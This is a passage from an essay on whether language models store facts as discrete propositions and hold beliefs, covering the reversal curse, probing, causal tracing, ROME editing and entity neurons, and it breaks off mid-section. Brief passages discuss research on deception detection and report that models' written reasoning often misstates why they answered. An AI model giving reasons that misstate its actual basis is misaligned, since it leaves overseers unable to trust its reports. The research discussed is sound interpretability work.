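A model might fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet pick Oasis from a list. When the questions were multiple-choice, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the connection in both directions, and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

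That inference goes too far, because once a list puts "Oasis" in the prompt, the model can use the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk and check whether it fits the question. Reasoning before answering may help in the same way, if the model names some bands and checks each one. So the result is compatible with a fact that the model can retrieve only by starting from the band.

But one-way access does not show that no proposition is stored. A printed telephone directory is sorted by name, so finding the owner of a number could take days, but each entry still pairs a particular person with a particular number. People have similar limits. Berglund and colleagues mention that reciting the alphabet is slower backwards than forwards. Someone who has to start from J to work out which letter comes before M surely already knew that it was L. Calderon and colleagues compare their results with the feeling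 of knowing, in which people cannot recall an answer but correctly expect to recognize it.

The comparison has limits, since Berglund and colleagues knew of no human case as extreme as GPT-3's complete failure. But their probability test does not settle the matter. It measured how likely the model was to produce "Daphne Barrington" after the description, so the model had to start predicting the name before it could use the name to retrieve anything. Given the name, the same model often produced the description, so it had stored information connecting the two but lacked a way to get from the description to the name.

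The reversal curse is good evidence against the view that a model stores a list of sentences that general rules can search by subject or by object, as in the Advice Taker. It is much weaker evidence that the model stores no propositions at all. To support that conclusion, associationists need to show that what the model stores is tied to particular words.

### Facts across wordings and languages

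For facts that models learned in training, the evidence on wording mostly counts against the view that only word associations are stored. Calderon and colleagues asked each question once in language close to the Wikipedia article and once in a more natural phrasing, and found no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons. This result concerns only the models' answers, and a model could in principle have learned a separate link for each phrasing. But it would need a very large number of links, and those for phrasings unlike the source would have to be just as reliable as the rest.

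Translation is a more demanding test, because the words may have nothing in common. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) traced how two multilingual models answer factual questions in different languages, comparing at successive layers how highly each model ranked the right answer in English and in the language of the question. At first, both versions rose together. In later layers, the English version fell back while the other kept rising. The study concludes that the models first retrieve the answer in a form not specific to any language, and only then put it into words.

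If so, a question in another language and its English translation can lead to the same intermediate result, and the stored link is not simply between two strings of words. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) adds that the model sometimes retrieves the fact and forms the correct answer internally in English, but then outputs a wrong one.

An associationist could object that the intermediate form is just English, and that the models might store English word associations and translate inputs and outputs. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) does describe the shared space as biased towards languages such as English, and reports that answers rarely agree across languages when the model fails to match the names of the entities involved. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) found that models recall facts about a country better in that country's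 own language. One model identified the city of Dharan correctly in Nepali but not in English, so at least some facts are not available in every language the model can use.

Even on the translation account, the link no longer depends on the wording of the prompt. The associationist can still make the weaker claim that the weights associate concepts instead of words. An association between Mary Lee Pfeiffer and Tom Cruise would still not amount to the proposition that she is his mother, because it leaves out the relation and which of them is the parent. The relation does affect models' answers, since asking for Cruise's mother and asking for his profession give different results. But if Wang and Sun are right about inconsistency, models may lack a single representation of Cruise that serves both when he is the subject of the question and when he is the answer.

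## The case that belief does not depend on how facts are stored

Some philosophers argue that having a belief depends on what a person or system does and would do, not on how it stores information. People worked out what their neighbours believed long before anyone knew that brains contain neurons. Someone who books a flight to Seattle to see the Space Needle evidently believes that the tower is there, and it is hard to imagine a discovery about her memory that would show otherwise. If these philosophers are right, localists and associationists disagree about how language models work, and resolving that disagreement would not settle whether the models have beliefs.

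### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by assuming that it has certain beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them. On his account, a form of interpretationism, anything whose behaviour the strategy reliably predicts is a believer. In 1995 he applied the idea to raccoons, arguing that a scientist might prefer to speak of a "data-structure" in the animal but would still use the ordinary logic of belief to predict what it does, so "you might as well call the state of the raccoon a belief". Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) quote this passage in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* to explain why they speak of a language model's beliefs. They add that Dennett attributed beliefs even to thermostats.

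The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions. Someone who believes that the Space Needle is in Seattle might be disposed to answer "Seattle" when asked where it is, to go to Seattle to see it, and to object when a guidebook places it in Paris. A person can have only some of these dispositions, which Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the same description may fit a language model whose answer varies with the wording of the prompt. It would also fit GPT-4, which could name Tom Cruise's mother but not her son. GPT-4 had some of the dispositions of a person who believes that she is his mother, and there may be no further question about whether it really believed this.

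Neither account requires beliefs to be separate, so the objection that Ramsey, Stich and Garon made to dispositions applies to neither. A more pressing worry is that if the standard for belief is low enough for thermostats to meet, it is trivial that language models have beliefs. The question is interesting only if someone specifies which dispositions matter and measures how many of them a model has.

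### Measuring belief-like behaviour

Hase and colleagues further trained two small transformers, RoBERTa-base and BART-base (roughly 100 million parameters each), to judge claims true or false or to answer factual questions. They then checked whether the models' answers were consistent, reasoning that a believer should show at least some logical consistency. They treated consistency as a matter of degree because a strict standard would exclude many beliefs that people sincerely hold.

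On one set of questions, a model gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 69.5 percent of the time, but on another, built from a large database of facts about people, it did so only 25.8 percent of the time. Consistency was higher when the original answer was correct. On the first set it was 92 percent for correct answers and 61 percent for wrong ones, so the errors were often unstable guesses rather than settled false beliefs.

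One test of logical consistency used pairs such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain", where the first claim implies the second. When the models correctly classified the first claim as true, they also classified the second correctly 85.6 percent of the time. A model that classifies the second claim as false should also classify the first as false, but the models did so only 16.5 percent of the time.

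The backward result makes the forward one much less impressive, because a model could come very close to both results without connecting the two claims. If it judged the claims independently and got each right 85 percent of the time, it would score 85 percent on the forward test and 15 percent on the backward one.

Hase and colleagues also changed answers by adjusting the weights. When they corrected a model that had wrongly rejected a claim, its accuracy on a claim that it implied rose from 58.3 to 75.5 percent. After ten corrections in a row, the best method reached only 61 percent. The corrections also changed unrelated answers. In the data about people, when they corrected one fact about a person, the model kept its answer to a logically unrelated question about the same person in at most 48 percent of cases.

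To map these effects, the researchers changed a model's verdict on each of 10,444 claims in turn and recorded which other verdicts changed. Each change altered about 180 others on average, and they could see no reason why one claim affected another. If changing claim A altered claim B, and changing B altered C, then changing A altered C only 67 percent of the time. A logically consistent model should score 100 percent. Some of this disorder may come from the editing, because adjusting many weights at once can disturb an answer even if nothing in the model connects it to the edited claim.

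Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had belief-like qualities "to only a limited extent". These models are tiny by present standards, so their scores are little evidence about current ones. But they show that this approach to belief can produce a negative result. On a dispositional account, a model whose answers are this inconsistent has few definite beliefs, even if it stores every fact in its own neuron.

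### Training for truth

A model that gives inconsistent answers might have beliefs and be irrational, or it might have no beliefs at all. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) compare a person who holds contradictory beliefs, and so falls short of a standard of rationality, with a toaster, to which the standard does not apply. They argue that the right comparison for a language model depends on what its developers trained it to do.

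The argument starts from the difference between believing and imagining. Someone who is not the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake by imagining that she is, but she does make one by believing it. A false belief is defective even if it has benefits.

This standard does not apply to the internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text. Whether those states are good depends on whether they help assign the right probabilities to the next word. Even if such a model represents the world, a false but simpler representation might predict the text better, and would then be good in this sense. Hofweber and colleagues therefore argue that these models have no beliefs, even if their internal states represent the world. On their view, GPT-2 XL would have no belief about the location of the Space Needle, however neatly it stored that location.

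Further training can change this. Developers often have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the weights to earn better ratings. If the raters reward true answers, being true becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and those states can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text selected for its truth, might have the same effect. They acknowledge that raters can reward only what they think is true.

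Once a model aims at truth, it has a reason to be consistent, because two contradictory answers cannot both be true. The same reasoning applies to degrees of confidence, or credences. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a claim p from its answers to the question whether p:

credence in p = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

If a model gives answers such as "yes" a probability of 60 percent, answers such as "no" 20 percent, and evasions 20 percent, its credence is 60/80, or 0.75, because evasions are excluded. This definition uses only output probabilities, so it works however the model stores the fact, though it would not work for a model that lies.

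Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that the Space Needle is in Seattle and also 0.6 that it is not. One can measure how far these credences are from the truth by counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, then adding up the squared differences. The total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 wherever the tower is. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.50, so they are closer to the truth in either case. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that are closer to the truth whatever the facts are, but this is a reason to obey those laws only for something that aims at the truth.

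On this account, an edit changes a model's beliefs from outside, without any reasoning by the model, but the resulting beliefs must still be coherent. If a model trained for truth places the Space Needle in Paris after an edit but still places it in the United States, the model is irrational. Hofweber and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell how often such inconsistency comes from irrationality, because the model also learned from text full of contradictions and its answers may simply reflect that text.

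Hofweber and colleagues agree with Dennett and Schwitzgebel that beliefs need no particular storage format, but they add a requirement about the model's history. They hold that, for belief, training on text selected for its truth differs from training on text that merely happens to be true. On their view, two models could have identical weights and give identical answers, yet only one would have beliefs. Anyone who identifies belief with dispositions has to reject this, because the two models have the same dispositions.

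### Reading propositions from activations

If beliefs need not be separate stored items, researchers need another way to find out what a model believes. Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to explain a system in terms of attitudes such as believing or wanting something to be true. The philosopher David Lewis posed a similar problem in 1974, asking how to work out what a man named Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. For a language model, the starting point would be its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment.

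Chalmers wants a running record of the system's attitudes, which he calls a thought log. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He proposes to count a model's representations and goals as attitudes in a broad sense that does not require a mind and applies even to a thermostat.

Chalmers states that none of this requires a language of thought. He adds that a system that believes p arguably believes "p or q" for every q. Someone who believes that the Space Needle is in Seattle also believes that it is in Seattle or Boston, in Seattle or Cairo, and so on without end. Nobody can store all of these separately, so at least some beliefs must be available without their own entries. A localist can reply that the Seattle belief has its own entry and the rest follow from it.

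In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a small version of such a log using probes, which are simple programs that learn to read information from a model's activations. They gave a 13-billion-parameter model short passages about the country, job and favourite food of two people, with sentences such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." The probes had to recover all six facts.

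One group of probes detected names, countries, jobs and foods in the activations at individual words. To work out who had which job, Feng and colleagues used an earlier finding that these activations are roughly a sum of two parts:

activation = part for the word's meaning + part for what it goes with

The second part is similar for "Greg" and "nurse" but different for "Greg" and "physicist". To isolate it, Feng and colleagues removed the differences the model used to match people with countries. They then looked for changes to the activations that would let the model answer correctly again. About 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to carry this information. The probes matched each job, country or food to the name with the most similar second part.

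The probes recovered all six facts from 97 percent of passages built from simple templates, 55 percent of those that another model had rewritten as stories, and 26 percent of the stories' Spanish translations. They still got most individual facts right in the stories. When asked directly, the model gave a complete set of correct answers for 100 percent of the template passages, 93 percent of the stories and 40 percent of the translations.

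Since the matching takes place outside the model, the probes might be combining pieces that the model never combines. Feng and colleagues tested this by swapping the 50-dimensional part between two names. The model then gave each person the other's country, so it does use this information to answer questions. This is better evidence of reusable, sentence-like parts than ROME provided. With 100 names and 100 countries, the probes could read 10,000 propositions without a separate entry for any of them.

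However, the probes do not detect the relation itself. Their output that someone lives in a country is based on the presence of a word such as "Laos", so they might output that Alice lives in Laos even when the input text describes her as having fled it.

These probes recover what the model has taken from the current passage, not what it stores permanently. Greg is invented, so the weights contain nothing about his job. If a passage placed the Space Needle in Paris, a similar probe should yield Paris, whatever the model learned in training. The experiment shows that one can read propositions from a system that has no separate entry for each, but not that the weights store long-term facts this way.

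### Many authors or a database

Some who think that belief does not depend on how facts are stored also deny that a language model has beliefs of its own. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, regards the model as a simulator of the many people who wrote its training text. He illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopaedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, but nothing in it identifies which kind of author wrote it.

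Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. Of the new articles it produced, 31 percent were consistent with the first kind of author, 33 percent with the second, and 36 percent only with the third. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author 98 percent of the time from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for the first kind of author, 89 percent of its output was what such authors would write. So the network represented an author's beliefs and used them to continue the text, but it had no consistent view of its own about the world.

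He argues that the same is true of models trained on the internet. In his view, it makes no sense to ask what the whole model believes, because only the authors it simulates in a given context have beliefs. He supports this with an experiment in which a model truthfully answered about 38 percent of a set of misleading questions. The figure rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

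On this view, a model uses the stored link between the Space Needle and Seattle to simulate authors, most of whom know where the tower is. Editing the link to place the tower in Paris changes what many of these simulated authors would write. Andreas criticizes Hase and colleagues in particular for attributing beliefs to whole models. His objection applies less to their models than to one that has only learned to predict text, because they had trained theirs to judge claims by a single standard of truth. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, training for truth can give a model beliefs even though it first learned from authors who disagreed with one another.

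Another sceptical view compares the model to a database. A reader can learn about the world from a dictionary, and tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Hofweber and colleagues use these examples to show that a model's correct answers do not by themselves establish that it knows or believes anything.

The comparison with a dictionary or snow is strongest for a model that only returns what it has stored, because neither draws conclusions from the information it carries or revises one piece of it when another changes. A model that could do these things reliably would be much less like a database, though Hofweber and colleagues would still ask whether its states aim at truth. The models that Hase and colleagues tested were still quite similar to a database.

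### Which belief caused the action?

In everyday psychology, as Ramsey and colleagues describe it, there is normally a fact about whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel or the one about the train. But he would have accused the butler in the same words either way, so we cannot tell from his behaviour which belief he relied on. If having a belief is only a matter of one's overall behaviour, it is hard to see what would make it true that he relied on one belief rather than the other.

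A language model's behaviour may not reveal what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that many different attributions of beliefs can lead to the same predictions, and that there may be no fact about which is correct. We can usually assume that a raccoon wants food, which helps us infer what it believes, but a language model's goals are themselves in dispute. If a model outputs that the Space Needle is in Paris, it may believe this, or it may be playing a part or following an instruction.

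An interpretationist can answer that further tests would often show which belief someone acted on. One could tell Clouseau that the train was running after all and see whether he withdraws the accusation. But even if he had not thought of the hotel before, he might now remember that it was closed and still accuse the butler. Asking for his reasons might help with Clouseau, but it is less reliable with a language model. Chalmers cites evidence that the reasoning that models write out often misstates why they gave an answer. An interpretationist could also accept that in some cases there is no fact about which belief led to the action, but that would mean giving up part of everyday psychology.

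A better reply is to count internal states as evidence without requiring a separate stored item for each belief. Lewis's problem already allows this, since it starts from all the physical facts about Karl, not just his behaviour. In a language model, the relevant states would be activations. Suppose Clouseau were a language model whose weights stored the facts about the train and the hotel inseparably. During a run, its activations might still represent that the train was out of service without representing anything about the hotel. If an experimenter changed that representation and the accusation disappeared, the belief about the train would have caused the accusation.

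When Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the template passages, the proportion of fully correct sets of answers fell from 100 to 7 percent, but the probes still recovered all six facts 98 percent of the time. The model's activations therefore suggest that it had read the passages correctly and then answered otherwise, whereas someone who saw only the answers might have concluded that it had misread them.

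The method is still far from settling a case like Clouseau's. Chalmers proposes extending thought logs to record which attitudes led to which others, but no broad and reliable technique for this exists yet. The reply also narrows the third view. Even if belief does not depend on how the weights store a fact, it does depend on what happens inside the model when it uses the fact, so experiments that intervene on those internal states remain relevant to what the model believes.

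## Does locating a fact show where it is stored?

Localists rely on causal tracing and editing experiments, which seem to support each other because ROME edits worked well at the site that causal tracing had picked out. But Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. If a particular layer stores a particular fact, edits to that fact should work best at that layer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this expectation one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that tracing results were almost useless for predicting where an edit would succeed.

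### Tracing and editing the same facts

They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

tracing effect = (P(restored) − P(corrupted)) / (P(clean) − P(corrupted))

An effect of 1 means that the restored outputs brought back all of the right answer's original probability. Separately, they used ROME to write a false object into each of nine layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new object's probability it achieved:

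rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

For example, an edit that raises "Sweden" from 20 to 90 percent scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

The tracing effects peaked at different layers for different facts, many of them in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, although ROME and MEMIT normally edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9. Yet ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

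Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8 percent.

These two percentages partly reflect how easy the edits were. Nearly every edit scored above 96 percent, so there was little variation to explain, and most of the 94.7 percent probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the others. Scores on reworded prompts are more informative because the choice of layer explained only 27.9 percent of their variation, which left much more for tracing to explain. Adding tracing explained only another 2.4 percentage points.

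Another possible explanation is that GPT-J spreads most facts so widely that an edit to any layer reaches part of the fact. To test this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects. Tracing added only 0.2 points for these facts. The overall result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

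### Erasing and forcing a fact

Writing a new fact might not require finding the old one, so Hase and colleagues also tried tasks in which the old fact should matter more. For the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain, for example, Fact Erasure meant changing the weights to make "Spain" less likely, without specifying a replacement. Fact Amplification meant making "Spain" more likely than it already was. They tried both tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning.

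Tracing improved the prediction of erasure success by at most 0.3 points, and of amplification by at most 1.1, even though knowing where the model stores a fact should help with erasing it. But erasure in this sense may not delete anything. An edit can make "Spain" less likely by adding a vector that counteracts it, while leaving whatever originally produced "Spain" in the weights.

A further variant, Fact Forcing, was designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. It adds noise to the university's name, as tracing does, and changes the weights so that the model answers "Spain" anyway. Tracing now added 2.7 points when one layer was fine-tuned and 3.2 when five were, the largest improvements in any condition, but only 0.3 with ROME. Even for Fact Forcing, editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

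This evidence comes from short English prompts and two models with at most 6 billion parameters. Tracing did not identify the best layer for editing a given fact, but Hase and colleagues do not conclude that it is worthless. It had correctly suggested the subject's last token as a good position for edits, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens.

### How an edit can work where the fact is not

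Hase and colleagues explain the mismatch by how information builds up in the residual stream. Each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what several others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they note that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters. They leave this puzzle unresolved.

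In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a more specific mechanism in experiments that change a model's activations along only one direction. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations are (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum. The first neuron distinguishes the two buildings, but the layer's second matrix ignores it. The second neuron would make the model more likely to answer "Paris" if it were active, but it is inactive for both buildings. The layer therefore contributes nothing to the model's knowledge of where the buildings are.

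An experimenter now copies the Eiffel Tower's value along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 into the run for the Colosseum. The value is 1/√2 for the Eiffel Tower and −1/√2 for the Colosseum, a difference of √2, so the Colosseum's activations become

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second neuron is now active, and the layer pushes the model towards "Paris". The experiment has created a connection that the model did not use before, which Makelov and colleagues call activating a dormant pathway. But the result looks as if the experimenter has found the direction that stores a building's location.

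They show that changing activations along one direction is approximately equivalent to making a rank-one change to the weights, as ROME does. In the example, a rank-one edit could make the second matrix respond to the first neuron, so that the Colosseum's activations (−1, 0) produce the push towards "Paris". The edit needs a layer whose activations for the Colosseum differ from those for other buildings, but the layer need not store the Colosseum's location. This would explain why ROME works at so many layers.

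### Influence, storage and a place to write

The disagreement between tracing and editing is easier to understand if we separate three claims about a part of a model: that it influences recall of a fact, that it stores the fact, and that it is a good place to write a new one. In the example of the receptionist, a bad night's sleep influences the directions she gives, but her tiredness does not store the layout of the building. The front desk is a good place for a note about the dentist's new floor, but her knowledge of the old floor did not come from the desk.

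Causal tracing gives evidence that a site influences the model's output, but that is not enough to show that the site stores the fact. One of the two sites with strong effects is the last token in the upper layers, and researchers do not take this as evidence that those layers store the answer.

A successful edit to part of a model is evidence that the part is a good place to edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether it also shows where a behavior is encoded, using a model's tendency to answer truthfully. They used a standard method to select the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Simple edits to these heads' activations improved truthfulness much more than simple edits to random heads did, as one would expect if the model encoded truthfulness in the selected heads.

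Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Training only the selected heads now worked about as well as training all of them, but training 16 random heads often did too. When they tested 24 heads one at a time, five matched the fully trained model, and none of the five distinguished true answers from false ones well. The earlier difference arose because the simple edit was weak. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that a location encodes the behaviour.

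ROME's high scores at almost every layer of GPT-J suggest that a single fact, such as a university's location, is about as easy to edit as a model's truthfulness. There may still be more ways to change truthfulness, because it is a broad tendency.

Evidence that a fact is stored in one part of the model has to come from the trained weights as they are. Removing the weights in that part should remove the fact, and the effect should be specific to that fact. The rest of the model must also be unable to supply the answer; otherwise, that part is at most one of several stores. Most localization experiments test only some of these conditions.

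### Recall in stages

It is also unclear what would count as the place where a transformer stores a fact, because different parts contribute different things to recalling it. According to Geva and colleagues, the early MLP layers add attributes to the subject's vector, information about the relation reaches the last position, and attention then extracts the answer from that vector. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on newer models, treats a similar account as standard.

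Geva and colleagues checked whether the early stage was necessary by giving later attention layers an older version of the subject's vector, taken before the MLP layers had added much to it. This lowered the rate at which attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL by up to half. Using older vectors for the rest of the prompt lowered the rate less, so the model seems to finish most of its processing of phrases such as "is located in" very early.

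Some information about a subject is present before the first block. Geva and colleagues converted the vectors in GPT-2's embedding table into vocabulary scores. For the best token of a subject's name, about 19 percent of the fifty top-scoring words were related to the subject, compared with close to half in the later blocks.

The later attention heads also hold information. In GPT-2 XL, about 150 heads had matrices that linked subjects to answers. These heads were mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some of the most often used ones contained hundreds of such links. If the early MLP layers add "Seattle" to the vector for the Space Needle as one attribute among many, and a later head also links the two, it is hard to say which stores the fact. Damage to either could lower the probability of "Seattle".

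These stages suggest another possibility, that no part of the model stores the whole proposition. The early layers may store that Seattle has something to do with the Space Needle, while later heads store how to pick out a place when the prompt asks for a location. The model would then combine the subject, relation and object only in its activations, when it processes the question. Geva and colleagues' experiments do not establish this, because reading vectors by converting them into words is only approximate, and blocking attention at some layers does not stop information that has already moved between positions.

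Tracing can also pick out a process that involves no stored fact about the subject. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where Lindgren was born, or it may be guessing from a Swedish-sounding name. If it is guessing, restoring the vector for her name would still bring back "Sweden", because it would restore the basis for the guess.

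Only part of the original localization claim still holds. Many models assemble information about a subject in the early and middle layers, at the subject's last token. There is little evidence that each fact has its own layer within that region.

### Neurons for one entity

Some neurons seem to be specific to one subject, although tracing does not assign single facts to single layers. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. An entity can be a person, place, organization or film.

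They gave each model prompts that named the same entity but concerned different attributes, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". They compared each neuron's activation at the end of the name with its usual activation on general prompts, which gave a standardized value z, and ranked the neurons by

stability = (average of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron scores highly if it is very active for the entity, regardless of what the prompt says about that entity. Dai and colleagues had done roughly the reverse, varying the wording while keeping the fact the same.

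The results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B. For 198 of 200 popular entities, the highest-ranked neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Yona and colleagues then suppressed these neurons by multiplying their activations by negative numbers. Multiplying the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3 reduced a measure of recall about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. By the study's criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons had a substantial effect specific to their entity. However, some of the lost recall may occur because a negative factor makes a neuron subtract what it normally adds, rather than just switching it off.

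They also tested whether activating the neuron was enough. In questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they replaced the vector at "X" with an average vector for entities and activated the neuron for Obama. They did this for 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name. The start of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens in 63.3 percent of cases, compared with 1.8 percent when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the result look better than a fixed strength would.

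The neurons respond to more than one form of a name. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron. "FBI" and the agency's full name also led to one neuron, as did versions of "Paris" in several scripts. An associationist would find this hard to explain by links between particular words.

But the effects were much weaker outside Qwen2.5. The table shows how many of the 200 entities had a neuron that passed the suppression test, and for how many of those activating the top-ranked neurons (up to five) also restored recall:

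| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo, suppressing one entity's neuron also affected recall about the comparison entity. Because the method ranks neurons individually, it may miss entities that a model represents with many neurons. The 200 entities are also all well known. The results are therefore good evidence that one model has entity cells, but weak evidence that most models do.

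Choe and colleagues found that early attention contributes more to recall in Qwen models than early MLP layers do, though they tested only 100 facts per model and their main Qwen model had only 1.5 billion parameters. Their finding may also seem to conflict with the Qwen results above, but both could be right if early attention combines the parts of a name and a neuron in an MLP layer then responds to the whole name.

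Even in Qwen2.5, some neurons are not specific to one entity. Yona and colleagues map Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid to the same neuron, which passed the suppression test for both. Japan and the Empire of Japan also share a neuron. The names in each pair end in the same word, so these neurons may respond partly to the last word. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons.

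### Neurons that recur across facts

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports nearly the opposite for knowledge neurons, which Dai and colleagues identified in BERT as responsible for particular facts. Balogh studied the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. He argues that 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons do what he calls routing. Some are active when the text is predictable. Others are active when it is not, and either make common words such as "the" and "in" more likely or make unsuitable words less likely.

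Balogh applied Dai and colleagues' scoring method to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of these were among the 27 routing neurons, and eight routing neurons each appeared for 16 to 19 prompts. If the routing neurons stored facts, one would expect different ones to appear for answers as unrelated as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au", the symbol for gold.

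When he set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. He thinks this happens because attention has already supplied the fact by this point, and these neurons compete with it by favouring common words. He compares them to highway signs, which affect where people drive without containing the destinations. He argues that the scoring method "conflates influence with storage".

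The rise is odd because, given how Dai and colleagues define the score, switching off a neuron with a high positive score should lower the probability of the right answer. The rise would make sense if the ranking counted large effects in either direction, or if the neurons behave differently when all 20 are off. In the first case, some of the neurons would not be knowledge neurons as Dai and colleagues define them.

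Another experiment supports Balogh's view of this layer without relying on those scores. For each of 160 factual prompts, he added up the contributions of the roughly 3,040 remaining neurons to see whether they could produce the answer alone. The right answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts, and for none of the 15 about capital cities. Most of the 18 allowed few plausible continuations. For example, "300,000 km per" calls for "second".

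Balogh's result may not apply to other layers or to BERT. He accepts that middle layers promote right answers before the last layer adjusts the prediction. He suggests that ROME changes routing rather than stored facts, but ROME edits a middle layer, which his experiments did not examine. In earlier experiments on BERT, suppressing a fact's knowledge neurons made the answer less likely, and Balogh leaves open whether those neurons store facts.

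His study does show that a high score on one prompt is not enough to establish that neurons store a fact. A researcher also has to check whether the same neurons score highly for unrelated facts, and whether the answer becomes less likely without them. The entity cells in Qwen2.5 do better on both checks, but each is connected to many facts.

### Entities and propositions

In Ramsey and colleagues' example, Henry forgot only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. Suppressing an entity cell would be more like making him forget everything about the keys. His representation of the keys would then be discrete, but his belief about where they are might not be separable from his other beliefs about them.

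An entity cell is more like a name than a sentence. "Barack Obama" is neither true nor false, so a neuron that stands for him cannot by itself be a belief about him, though it could be part of one. The Obama neuron seems to help the model answer questions about several of his attributes, which is some evidence that the model reuses it as the subject of different facts. To show that a model stores whole propositions built from reusable parts, researchers would also have to find such parts for relations and show how the weights combine them with subjects and objects.

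The facts may still be separate. Yona and colleagues describe entity cells as access points to information that may be spread over later parts of the model. So suppressing the neuron for Obama could block access to many separately stored facts about him, or to a single record that combines them.

A fact spread over ten layers could still be functionally discrete, like a sentence that a word processor stores in scattered pieces, so failing to find one location for a fact does not settle whether it is discrete. Conversely, suppressing the single neuron that Madrid shares with Atlético de Madrid impairs recall about both the city and the club. Finding out whether a model stores propositions separately therefore requires changing one fact about an entity and checking whether other facts about that entity change too.

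## What else changes when one fact is edited?

An edit that makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris should also change the country the model gives for the tower, but not the height. Checking the country tests inferential role, and checking the height tests discreteness.

The CounterFact scores for ROME cover neither point. In 2023, two research groups published tests of the facts connected with an edit.

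### Six tests around one edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a set of about 5,000 edits with test questions for each. The questions come from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples, and from rules that the researchers wrote by hand for 54 relations. In their main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling called Nicholas Carminowe. It illustrates six criteria:

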